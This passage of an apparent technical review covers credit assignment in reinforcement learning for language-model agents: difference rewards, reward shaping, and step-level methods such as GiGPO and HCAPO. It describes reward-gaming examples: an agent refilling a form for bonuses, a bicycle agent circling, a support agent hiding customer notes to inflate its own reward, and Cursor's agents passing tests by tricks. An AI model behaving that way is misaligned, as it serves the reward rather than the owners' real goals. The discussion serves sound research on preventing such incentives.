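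The reason is that the sum of the rewards can leave out information that the individual rewards contain. In these tasks, learning from the sum is as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every choice gets the same reward, so trying a poor choice doesn't help locate a better one. The two results are compatible because the first gives a useful guarantee only when coverability is moderate. Real tasks may rarely be this hard. Still, two steps are enough to produce the exponential gap, so a task's length is a poor guide to how much information is lost by giving only a final reward.

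### Two studies of long tasks

Episode length itself adds noise. A policy-gradient update sums one term per action and multiplies the sum by the final reward. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) approximates the update's variance as the variance of the reward times the variance of the sum. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps.

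They tested this on Sudoku with a 4-billion-parameter model, which filled in one cell per move and received a reward only for solving the whole puzzle. With 5 empty cells, the better of two GRPO runs raised the success rate from 64% to 85%. With 10 cells it rose from 31% to 68%, and with 15 from 10% to 41%. PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline, had the highest success rate with 5 empty cells, at 91%, but fell to zero with 15 because the second model had too few successes to learn from. Each test set held only 32 puzzles, so small differences mean little, but PPO's drop from 91% to zero is large.

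Extra cells could make a puzzle harder to reason about as well as longer to solve. To separate these effects, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, constructed tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in how many actions a solution took. They used Sudoku and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. The main model had 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's *horizon length*, an index entry on the study. Greater length alone made training unstable. The model rarely found a full solution, and when it failed, the training procedure could not isolate the moves that caused the failure.

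Kim and colleagues got better results by shortening the task, either by letting the model make several moves in one action or by dividing the puzzle into subgoals. Models trained on shortened tasks also did better on longer versions not seen in training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that models trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells could then solve some with 45.

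In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a reward at the end is enough. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which the agent writes code to carry out a user's request. An episode could last 50 turns, and the agent earned a reward of 1 only if the final state passed every test. Success on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With a longer limit at test time, their entry on the public leaderboard scored 86.9% and took first place in February 2026.

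Their explanation starts from the fact that a GRPO group teaches the model nothing unless it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts is mixed with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts and an 81% chance in 32. Earlier work on AppWorld had used at most 8 attempts per task, and some researchers had dropped the hardest tasks because they considered them harmful to training. Pu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks in each of 90 training steps, for a total of 259,200 episodes.

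They then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time. Using groups of 8 lowered the result by 16.4 points, although that run also used a quarter as many episodes. Dividing each batch between two successive updates, so that the second learned from slightly outdated behavior, lowered it by 17.4 points. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.0. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, which other researchers had thought necessary, lowered it by 1.8, a difference too small to interpret from one run per setting.

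The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because in both, training fails when the model almost never succeeds. Kim and colleagues make success more likely by shortening the task, while Pu and colleagues run enough attempts to catch the rare successes. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and each does so 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 7.7% of the time, and a group of about 20 attempts has an 80% chance of containing a success. At 90% per step, the task succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the same chance requires about 310 attempts. More attempts therefore work well for a model that is already fairly competent, as the AppWorld model was. The number needed grows exponentially with task length, so for a weaker model or a much longer task, the trainer has to shorten the task or score its parts, as step-level credit methods do.

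Pu and colleagues also used a version of Kim and colleagues' recommendation. They trained with a limit of 50 turns and tested with 100, which raised average success from 79.5% to 83.2%. This explanation of the disagreement is still an inference, because the studies differ in model, task and algorithm. Running both remedies on the same tasks would test it directly.

### Long tasks and outside causes

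Outside causes have little or no effect on results in the tasks this literature studies, which matters to trainers who read it for advice on retention or profit. In Sudoku and Rush Hour, only the player's moves decide the result, and AppWorld comes close to that. A very long task can have no outside causes, while the result of a very short one, such as recommending a kettle, can depend mostly on them.

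Most research on long-horizon agents is about length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, examines what fails first when a task outgrows one context window (the text a model can take in at once) or one uninterrupted attempt. The agent itself causes some of that length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, because repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. In Zheng and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, GRPO-trained agents often used up their limit of 45 turns on puzzles that need 15. As an agent improves, it adds fewer unnecessary steps, but its improvement does not reduce the effect of the rival shop's sale.

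Pu and colleagues encountered server faults, an outside cause of failure, and built their system to exclude them automatically. They point out that with a reward of 0 or 1, a crash would otherwise look just like a mistake by the agent. If the system could attribute a crash to its own machinery, it discarded the episode before scoring. If the agent's code had exhausted the memory, the episode counted as a failure. A shop can't filter its results this way because it has no log of which customers would have left anyway.

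The formula for mixed groups also stops being a useful guide when luck decides most results. If 80% of customers renew regardless of what the agent writes, a group of eight similar customers will contain both renewals and cancellations 83% of the time. Each of these mixed groups counts as informative under the AppWorld criterion, but almost all the variation within them is luck. Larger groups help only by averaging out that luck, at the slow rate given by the sample-size rule.

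In Zheng and colleagues' approximation, the reward's variance is multiplied by the number of steps. Their alternative to policy gradients, *evolution strategies*, changes the model's parameters at random once per episode and keeps the changes that score well. It reached 53% on the 15-cell Sudokus, compared with 41% for GRPO. It removes the number of steps from the formula but not the reward's variance. Similarly, cutting a support conversation from thirty replies to three would make it easier to find the reply that mattered, but some customers would still cancel for unrelated reasons, such as moving abroad.

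## When many agents share one result, how can each learn its part?

In the late 1990s, NASA researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer wanted to control large systems, such as satellite constellations and communication networks, by giving each component its own learning program. They had to choose a reward for each program so that the programs, learning separately, would together raise a single number that rated the whole system. Their theory, set out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), is the most exact statement of the tradeoff between narrow and broad targets.

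### Two requirements for a reward

Let a be one agent's move, o the moves of all the other agents, and G(a, o) the result they share. (G no longer stands for the return.) The agent's own reward is g(a, o). The reward is *factored* if, for any two moves a and a′ and any o,

g(a, o) ≥ g(a′, o) exactly when G(a, o) ≥ G(a′, o)

In words, with the other agents' moves held fixed, whatever raises the agent's reward also raises the shared result. *Learnability* is a ratio of signal to noise:

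learnability = (average change in g when only a changes) / (average change in g when only o changes)

Suppose the shop's support agent works alongside a pricing agent and a warehouse agent, and their shared result is the day's profit. A selfish reward, such as the number of tickets the support agent closes, depends only on that agent's own actions, so its learnability is unlimited. But it is not factored, because the agent can close more tickets by skipping a warning that would have been worth more to the shop. A team reward, which gives every agent the whole profit, is factored by definition because g equals G. But its learnability is low and falls as the team grows, which is why 20 agents sharing a total needed at least 20 times as many tickets.

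A *difference reward* is the shared result minus what it would have been without this agent's contribution. It is factored, and it is usually far more learnable than the team reward. The proof takes two lines. Let h(o) be any quantity that the agent cannot affect, and set

D(a, o) = G(a, o) − h(o)

If the agent switches from a′ to a while the others stay put, h(o) cancels:

D(a, o) − D(a′, o) = G(a, o) − G(a′, o)

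So the reward rises exactly when the shared result does, and by the same amount.

A factored reward therefore doesn't have to cover the whole result. A difference reward can leave out most of the shop's profit and still be factored, as long as the agent's actions don't affect the part left out. But the guarantee is only relative to G. If profit includes revenue from customers an agent has misled, that agent's difference reward includes that revenue too.

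Dividing the result instead, so that the agents' shares add up to G, fails because an agent can raise its own share while lowering the total. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic, where the city's goal is the sum of the drivers' goals. Anything that gets every driver home sooner also serves the city, but each driver chooses only for himself, and a choice that gets him home a minute sooner can delay the others by ten.

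### Two ways to fill in the missing agent

The first standard choice of h replaces the agent's move with a fixed default c, often "do nothing":

Wonderful Life utility = G(a, o) − G(c, o)

The name comes from Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. The second choice subtracts the average result over the moves that the agent might have made, each weighted by its probability p:

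Aristocrat utility = G(a, o) − Σ p(a′) G(a′, o)

This difference reward is an advantage whose baseline accounts for the other agents' moves. According to Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is the most learnable difference reward under mild approximations, but it can be hard to compute because it requires the result of every alternative move.

This example covers one day at the shop and uses invented figures. The pricing agent can hold a sale, which brings in £100, or keep the full price, which brings in £200. The support agent can answer tickets all day, which is worth £20, or take time out to warn the warehouse about faulty kettles. A day with a warning is worth £40 if the warehouse agent is inspecting stock and £10 if it is only shipping. Inspecting costs £5. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for answering tickets and the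 second is for warning. The default move is to do nothing, and the Aristocrat average weights the two moves equally.

| The other agents | Profit (team reward) | Wonderful Life | Aristocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, shipping | 120 / 110 | 20 / 10 | +5 / −5 |
| Sale, inspecting | 115 / 135 | 20 / 40 | −10 / +10 |
| Full price, shipping | 220 / 210 | 20 / 10 | +5 / −5 |
| Full price, inspecting | 215 / 235 | 20 / 40 | −10 / +10 |

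All three rewards necessarily favor the same move in every row, but they differ in how much data the agent needs. If the other two agents choose at random and the support agent can't see their choices, warning is better by £5 on average. By the sample-size rule, detecting that difference from profit takes about 1,600 days of each move, because the pricing agent's swings of £100 obscure it. It takes about 70 days of each with the Wonderful Life reward and about 35 with the Aristocrat reward. A reward for closed tickets would need only a day of each, but the agent would learn to keep answering tickets even when the warehouse is inspecting.

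The last 35 days are needed because the value of a warning depends on the warehouse agent, so no reward that leaves out the warehouse agent can be right in every row. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point with a shared result equal to x times y, where one agent sets x and another sets y. Raising x helps if y is positive and hurts if y is negative, so a reward that depends on x alone must sometimes be wrong. A reward therefore can't always be both perfectly learnable and perfectly factored. But if the support agent could see whether the warehouse was inspecting, the Aristocrat reward for each move would be constant, and one day of each would be enough.

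Apart from such interactions, a broad outcome is harder to learn from only to the extent that the trainer doesn't know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the trainer can calculate what the day's profit would have been in that case, the agent can learn from the whole profit with a small fraction of the training it would otherwise need.

The same table shows a gap in the theory. When the warehouse agent is shipping and the support agent is answering tickets, switching only the first to inspecting loses £5 and switching only the second to warning loses £10, but switching both gains £15. A factored reward's guarantee covers only one agent changing at a time, so both agents may keep doing what they were doing. A team reward has the same weakness.

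### The bar experiments

The NASA researchers began with simulated communication networks, where routers trained on difference rewards carried significantly more traffic than routers that each sent their packets by the quickest path. They then turned to the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, in which people decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In the version in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999), 168 agents each picked one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, so there were four times as many agents as the bar could comfortably hold over the week. Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward for each night and mostly chose nights with high estimates.

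The researchers compared three rewards over 50 runs each. One divided each night's value equally among its visitors, one gave every agent the value of the whole week, and one was the Wonderful Life reward. When all nights counted equally, typical results at week 2,000 were as follows:

| Reward | Value of the week | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.25 | Spread evenly, about 24 a night |
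| Team reward | 6.01 | Still learning |
| Wonderful Life | 13.05 | Six on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh |

The lopsided arrangement is the best one available because it sacrifices one night to keep the other six valuable. Equal shares lead agents away from it, since a 25th visitor to a crowded night still receives a share even though the visit lowers the night's value for everyone. The total fell as agents learned from this reward. Under the Wonderful Life reward, the 25th visitor's reward is negative. A 133rd visitor to the sacrificed night does almost no harm, because that night is already worthless.

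The team reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the Wonderful Life reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the Wonderful Life reward. The team reward worked well with few agents but worse as their number grew, while the Wonderful Life reward was hardly affected.

Later tests by the same group gave similar results. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari assigned one agent to each of 20 items that had to fit into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the agents used 3.32 bins on average with Wonderful Life rewards and 7.84 with a team reward. Any default move keeps the reward factored, but some make it more learnable than others. In a simulated market for music formats, the default "choose no format" did worse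 than "choose every format", even though the first is essentially the Groves mechanism, an established economic scheme that pays people for their marginal contribution.

These conditions favored the method. The experimenters had written the formula for G, so they needed only one line of arithmetic to calculate what the result would have been without a given agent.

### Learning to predict the counterfactual

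In the video game StarCraft, a trainer can't restore an exact earlier moment and replay it with one soldier acting differently. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, therefore trained a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the team's return from the situation and all the agents' moves. Their method, COMA, uses the critic to score each move one agent could have made while the others' moves stay fixed. It then subtracts the average of these scores from the score of the move the agent actually made, as in the Aristocrat utility. With five marines on each side, agents trained this way won 81% of their games. Agents trained with the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline won 71%, and agents that learned independently won 63% at best.

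In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) measured how much errors in a critic's predictions matter. In one task, a team of rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Rovers with exact difference rewards learned good policies at every team size. COMA and a simpler method, in which a network predicted only the immediate reward, did well with three rovers but fell short with larger teams. The simpler method always beat COMA. In a second task, where predators chased a single prey, the simpler method nearly matched exact difference rewards. With larger teams, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the team reward.

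Castellini and colleagues traced much of this to situations that were rare in the networks' training. This weakness matters here because a counterfactual often concerns a move that the agent seldom makes. Their simpler method uses the real reward for what happened and a prediction only for the part it subtracts, so prediction errors add noise but do not bias the average update. COMA predicts both parts, so its errors can also push training in the wrong direction.

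### Teams of language models

A text exchange between language models is easier to replay than a battle in a video game. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem, with a Solver, which reads it and answers. Under a shared reward, the Thinker gets full credit even for problems that the Solver would have answered correctly alone. The paper's method instead has the Solver also try each problem without the Thinker, and rewards the Thinker for the difference between the two results.

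In the main comparison, the gains over the shared reward were modest, with accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rising by 1 to 2.2 points for all four base models. On a smaller set of contest problems, one model did 12.5 points worse. The method also made extra calls to the answer checker, so the two approaches didn't use equal resources.

Another drawback of removing an agent is that it gives the remaining agents unfamiliar input. A Solver that normally reads a plan now gets a blank, so its score partly reflects how well it handles the missing plan. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that more runs do not reduce the resulting error. The error is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

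Chen, Sun and colleagues' own method, C3, replaces an agent's message but leaves the agent in place. If a log records everything the agents read, a trainer can return to the moment before a message, insert a different one and let the rest of the team finish. The researchers tested this on two agents, one that wrote a plan and one that wrote a solution. They ranked alternative plans by running each one four times, then compared that ranking with one based on 16 fresh runs. The correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such 16-run rankings. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.29.

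Better credit assignment also improved the team's accuracy. With eight final answers per problem for every method, C3 reached 82.8% on the 500 problems, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same score and 69.3% with a learned critic. C3 also needed only 10 messages per problem, because four solutions can share one plan, while eight separate runs would have needed 16.

An agent can learn little from even an exact counterfactual if its choice hardly affects the result. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the runs for the team's first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise had only about doubled; the main cause of the drop was that the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the final answer.

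Other recent papers vary what the trainer replays. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) replays a team's whole policy with and without a request for information, in simulated worlds that look identical to the agents. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random events in the real and counterfactual runs, so that shared luck cancels out.

### What a counterfactual costs

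A trainer can get a counterfactual from a simulator, a predictive model or an experiment. A simulator needs at least one extra run for each agent, and the computation grows quickly if the trainer wants to assign credit to single messages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) includes only one method that does this, C3, and notes that it needs more computation as the log gets longer and the number of messages grows. Replaying a log also requires that it contain everything relevant. Chen, Sun and colleagues allow random components if the trainer can redraw them, but they offer no guarantee when the result depends on part of the outside world that text can't restore, such as a shop's customers.

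That leaves the shop's owner with experiments. She could switch the support agent off for a random tenth of customers and compare their renewals with everyone else's. This measures the agent's average contribution without a simulator. But the sample-size rule still applies, so estimating what would have happened without the agent takes the same large amount of data that made renewals hard to use as a reward.

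A counterfactual can also be wrong about which other agents the agent influences. Wolpert and Tumer built a version of the bar problem in which each "leader" had two followers who always went on the same night as the leader. Suppose the three together produce a value of 1 on night one and 0 on night zero. When they go on night one, the correct difference reward subtracts the value with all three moved to night zero, so the leader receives 1 − 0 = 1. An incorrect one moves only the leader and leaves the followers on night one, a combination that could never occur. If the formula gives that combination a value of 2, the leader receives 1 − 2 = −1 for the better night and learns to choose the worse one. In the experiments, such errors made the total fall as the agents learned. The researchers fixed the problem by checking which agents' attendance moved together and adding those agents to the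 counterfactual. The system then quickly reached the best result.

The proof that difference rewards are factored assumes that the agent cannot affect the subtracted term. An agent that can affect it can also earn reward by making the outcome without it worse. Suppose the shop's profit is £120 a day with the support agent and would be £100 without it, so the agent's reward is £20. The agent then starts keeping customers' details in notes that its colleagues can't read. Profit falls to £118, but it would now be only £80 without the agent, so the agent's reward rises to £38 even though the shop earns less.

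Both language-model methods guard against a simple form of this. Li and colleagues require that the run without an agent not depend on what that agent wrote in the real run, and C3 compares each message with an average that excludes it. These precautions work within a single run, but they don't help if the trainer rewards an agent for a whole week and its work on Monday changes how well its colleagues could manage without it on Friday.

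## Can a final result be divided among the steps that led to it?

It is hard to tell how much each of a single agent's actions in a long task contributed to the final result, just as it is hard to tell how much each member of a team contributed to a shared profit. A support conversation, for example, may take thirty steps and receive only one score at the end. The trainer can add rewards for intermediate steps, or keep the final reward unchanged and estimate how much each step contributed to it. Either method can end up training the agent toward something narrower than the final result.

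### Rewards for progress

The simplest addition is a *milestone bonus*, an extra reward for getting partway. Suppose an agent handling a customer's refund has to find the order, fill in a refund form and send it. The final reward is 1 if the refund goes through. The owner adds 0.3 for finding the order and 0.3 each time the agent fills in the form. An agent that does the job properly earns 1.6, but one that finds the order and then fills in the form five times, clearing it after each, earns 1.8 without ever sending it.

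Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in the 1990s when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the program for moving toward the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again during the part of each lap that approached the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

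Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The trainer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising that situation is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so progress earns reward and going backwards costs it. Take an episode that passes through situations s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and set the potential of every ending to zero. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

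(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel, leaving only the first and last potentials. The last one is zero, so the return with shaping is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Difference rewards also preserve the best policy, because the trainer subtracts something the agent can't affect. The endings need equal potentials because otherwise the sum would favor some endings over others.

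In the refund example, suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 0.2 for a new ticket, 0.5 once the agent has found the order, 0.8 once it has filled in the form, and 0 at the end. An agent that does the job properly receives rewards of 0.3, then 0.3, then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

| What the agent does | Final reward | Total with milestone bonuses | Total with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order, fills in the form, sends it | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
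| Same, but clears and refills the form once | 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Fills in the form five times, never sends it | 0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Rewarding each milestone only once would stop the refilling, but it would still change the target. Suppose the agent could always satisfy this customer by sending a replacement kettle, while a refund goes through only six times in ten. The replacement earns 1. The refund earns 0.6 on average plus 0.6 in one-time bonuses, a total of 1.2, so the agent learns to prefer the refund. With potentials, the replacement comes out ahead, with a total of 0.8 against 0.4 for the refund.

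Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A trainer who wants to use such an addition therefore needs to know more about the task.

The guarantee is of limited use because a potential adds no new information about the result. With γ = 1, shaping lowers the return from step t onward by exactly Φ(sₜ), so the potential acts as a baseline. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result. For learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, adding the shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting those estimates from the potential. A good potential speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither can remove the effect of luck after the step.

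Potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO as most trainers use it, with one advantage per attempt. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping lowers each attempt's total reward by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

### Learned scores for steps

Few people could write sensible potentials for every turn of a support conversation. A process reward model learns to score the steps instead. Having people label the steps is expensive, and *The Horizon Gap* finds that nearly all recent work in this area tries to get step-level scores without such labels.

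One way to score a step is to have the agent finish the task several times from that point and record how often it succeeds. If six of eight continuations succeed after the agent has found the order, the scoring model learns to give that point a score of 0.75. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a system by Choudhury that builds its scores from such continuations, and another called AgentPRM that rates an action by its promise and its progress toward the goal.

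How the trainer turns the score into reward matters as much as how accurate the score is. If the agent receives the score itself at every step, ten idle turns at 0.75 give it 7.5, far more than finishing the job would. If it receives the *change* in score instead, the score acts as a potential, and even a very inaccurate score leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the scoring model stays fixed and all endings score zero.

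Some models are trained on people's labels of which steps look right. If the trainer uses such a model's scores directly as the reward, the agent is trained toward the labelers' idea of a correct step instead of the final result. That idea may leave out much of what made the result good. Zhang counts process reward models, critics and AI judges as proxies until someone has calibrated their scores against what happens when the agent actually takes a different step.

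### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

The other approach leaves the reward as it is and changes how the learning algorithm spreads the advantage over the steps. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, GiGPO. When a model makes eight attempts at one task, many of them pass through the same web page or the same room. GiGPO finds these repeated situations after the fact and compares what followed each action taken there. An action's total advantage is

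A = (advantage of the whole attempt) + ω · (advantage among actions taken in the same situation)

where ω is a weight, which the researchers set to 1.

They illustrate it with a page of search results in a simulated web store. In one attempt, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another, it moves to the next page and never finds the item. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95, the right click comes two steps before the purchase and the wrong click comes four steps before it. The discounted returns are then 0.90 for the right item, 0.81 for the wrong item and 0 for the next page. This ranking is correct, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because its return is above the mean of 0.57. Its return is that high because the agent recovered from the mistake and bought the right item.

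GiGPO keeps the final result as its target, though discounting adds a slight preference for speed. In a support agent, this would slightly discourage asking the customer a clarifying question. The method assumes that situations repeat and that situations that look the same are the same. If none repeat, it reduces to GRPO.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on two standard simulators. In ALFWorld, the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household chore through text commands, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In WebShop, it searches a store of 1.1 million products for one that matches a written request. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GiGPO and with GRPO, using identical settings and three random seeds. For the smaller model, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 65.0% on WebShop. GiGPO's comparison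 of steps added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. Removing either term of the advantage made the results clearly worse.

This is good evidence because only the credit rule changed. But more than 65% of the situations in ALFWorld recurred, partly because it is a simulator where eight attempts start in the same kitchen.

### Credit in hindsight

Situations don't have to repeat if the trainer can judge an action by looking back from the result. Suppose the agent asks for the order number in half of all conversations but in 75% of those that end well. The ratio of the two is 1.5, and by Bayes' rule

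P(action | situation, success) / P(action | situation) = P(success | situation, action) / P(success | situation)

so asking makes success 1.5 times as likely as it is on average.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this ratio with the agent's own model. After an attempt, its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. HCAPO multiplies the final reward by the resulting ratio and adds a credit term based on the product to the usual GRPO advantage. It therefore assumes that the model can identify which steps mattered when given the outcome. The ratio does not help with failed attempts, because multiplying a reward of zero by it still gives zero.

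With the larger model, HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. GiGPO scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, and its gap from HCAPO is well within the spread between seeds, so on this evidence the two methods are about equal. HCAPO's agents learned to finish WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. HCAPO's extra scoring takes 8.3% of the training time.

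HCAPO's calculation also departs from the formula that justifies it. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score over the attempt, whereas the formula divides by the action's probability before the outcome was known. An action that was always likely, such as greeting the customer, can therefore score well without having helped. Their method scores every action both with and without the outcome in the prompt.

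A more basic difficulty is deciding how much of the outcome to reveal. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different final situation, hindsight credit is no better than giving the whole reward to every action. For example, if the final transcript includes "here is my order number", it is nearly certain that the agent asked for the number, and just as certain that it took every useless action that left a trace. They got less noisy credit by conditioning on the reward alone, or on a learned description of whatever produced it, whereas HCAPO conditions on the final state.

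*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent periodically summarize its work and cite the turns it considers important, which then get extra credit. An agent could cite every turn, so the trainer compares the citations with those from other attempts and withdraws the bonus from turns that failed attempts also cited. On a test set of 83 hard search questions, this method beat the best competing one by 8.5 points (about seven questions) with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points (about five questions) with a 32-billion-parameter model.

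### How much weight a single step should get

GiGPO adds its two kinds of credit in the same proportion at every step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, GACA, that varies the mix. It computes how improbable each of the agent's messages was, per token, under the agent's own model, and divides by the average over the attempt to get a surprise score c. The step's advantage is then

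A = (1 − λ) · (whole-attempt advantage) + λ · (same-situation advantage), with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

A message of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the comparison with other actions, and a message at least twice as surprising gets all of it. This assumes that surprise marks the points where the agent had a real choice. The researchers checked this on 32 pairs of moments from ALFWorld attempts. At the more surprising moment of each pair, two fresh samples from the model chose different actions 18% of the time, compared with 10% at the less surprising one. The link may be weaker in a support conversation, where the same reply can be phrased in many ways and unusual wording would also count as surprise.

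The reported success rates, in percent, look like steady progress. The table includes ECPO, a 2026 correction to GiGPO meant to discount lucky actions.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| ECPO | 92.7 | 91.9 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

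In the last row, roughly 13 of the 24 points gained over GRPO on the small ALFWorld model came from something other than finer credit, such as longer training. The GACA paper quotes its GRPO figure from Feng and colleagues, but the same model reached 85.9% when trained in GACA's own setup with whole-attempt credit only. Using only same-situation credit gave 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two gave 93.1%. Under matched conditions, mixing the two kinds of credit therefore gained about 7 points, and varying the mixture gained about 4 more.

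Even the 4 points are uncertain, because the result for each model size comes from one training run, evaluated three times. In another control, the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt, and success fell to 88.5%, compared with 92.4% for a fixed mixture with nearly the same average weight. Repeated training runs would be needed to tell whether misplaced weights reduce success or two runs can differ by 4 points by chance.

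Published figures for GiGPO vary about as much. On ALFWorld with the small model, it scored 86.7% in the original paper and 90.9% in the comparison in *RELACE*. A later version with updated software and a longer memory reached 93.3%.

### Correcting one step with a hint

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its agent on attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One bad call among hundreds barely affects whether the code works, so the final reward does almost nothing to discourage it.

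To correct this, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the faulty message. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model *without* the hint toward those probabilities for that message only, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the final result continues.

Hints only work if someone or something can spot the bad message and knows what would have been better, and if the model can act on the advice. They also add a second target, which is whatever the hint writer wants. That can be an advantage, as when Cursor used hints for coding style and for how the model communicates with users, which tests of the finished code mostly don't measure. But hints don't remove the incentive to pass the tests by a trick, and Cursor found such tricks in the same training run.

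Cursor does not report the effect of the hints alone. Composer 2.5 did substantially better than its predecessor, but the company also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so we can't tell how much the hints contributed.

### When finer credit misleads

Making more comparisons from the same data leaves less data for each. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ECPO, gives an example from ALFWorld in which eight attempts reach the same situation. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and happens to succeed.

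The average success rate is 7/8. After GiGPO divides by the standard deviation, each success gets a step advantage of +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Action B therefore gets +0.38, while action A averages −0.05. The update favors B based on a single attempt, although B might fail half the time if the agent tried it more often.

This problem gets worse as training goes on. A competent agent mostly takes the same action in a given situation, so the other actions it occasionally takes appear only once each. During training, the share of repeated situations in which the agent tried some action several times, but might have tried others only once, rose from 9% to 28%, and the reward began to fluctuate.

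ECPO first pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action toward the average for that situation. It then multiplies the step credit by the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains:

weight ≈ (variance between actions) / (variance between actions + variance within actions)

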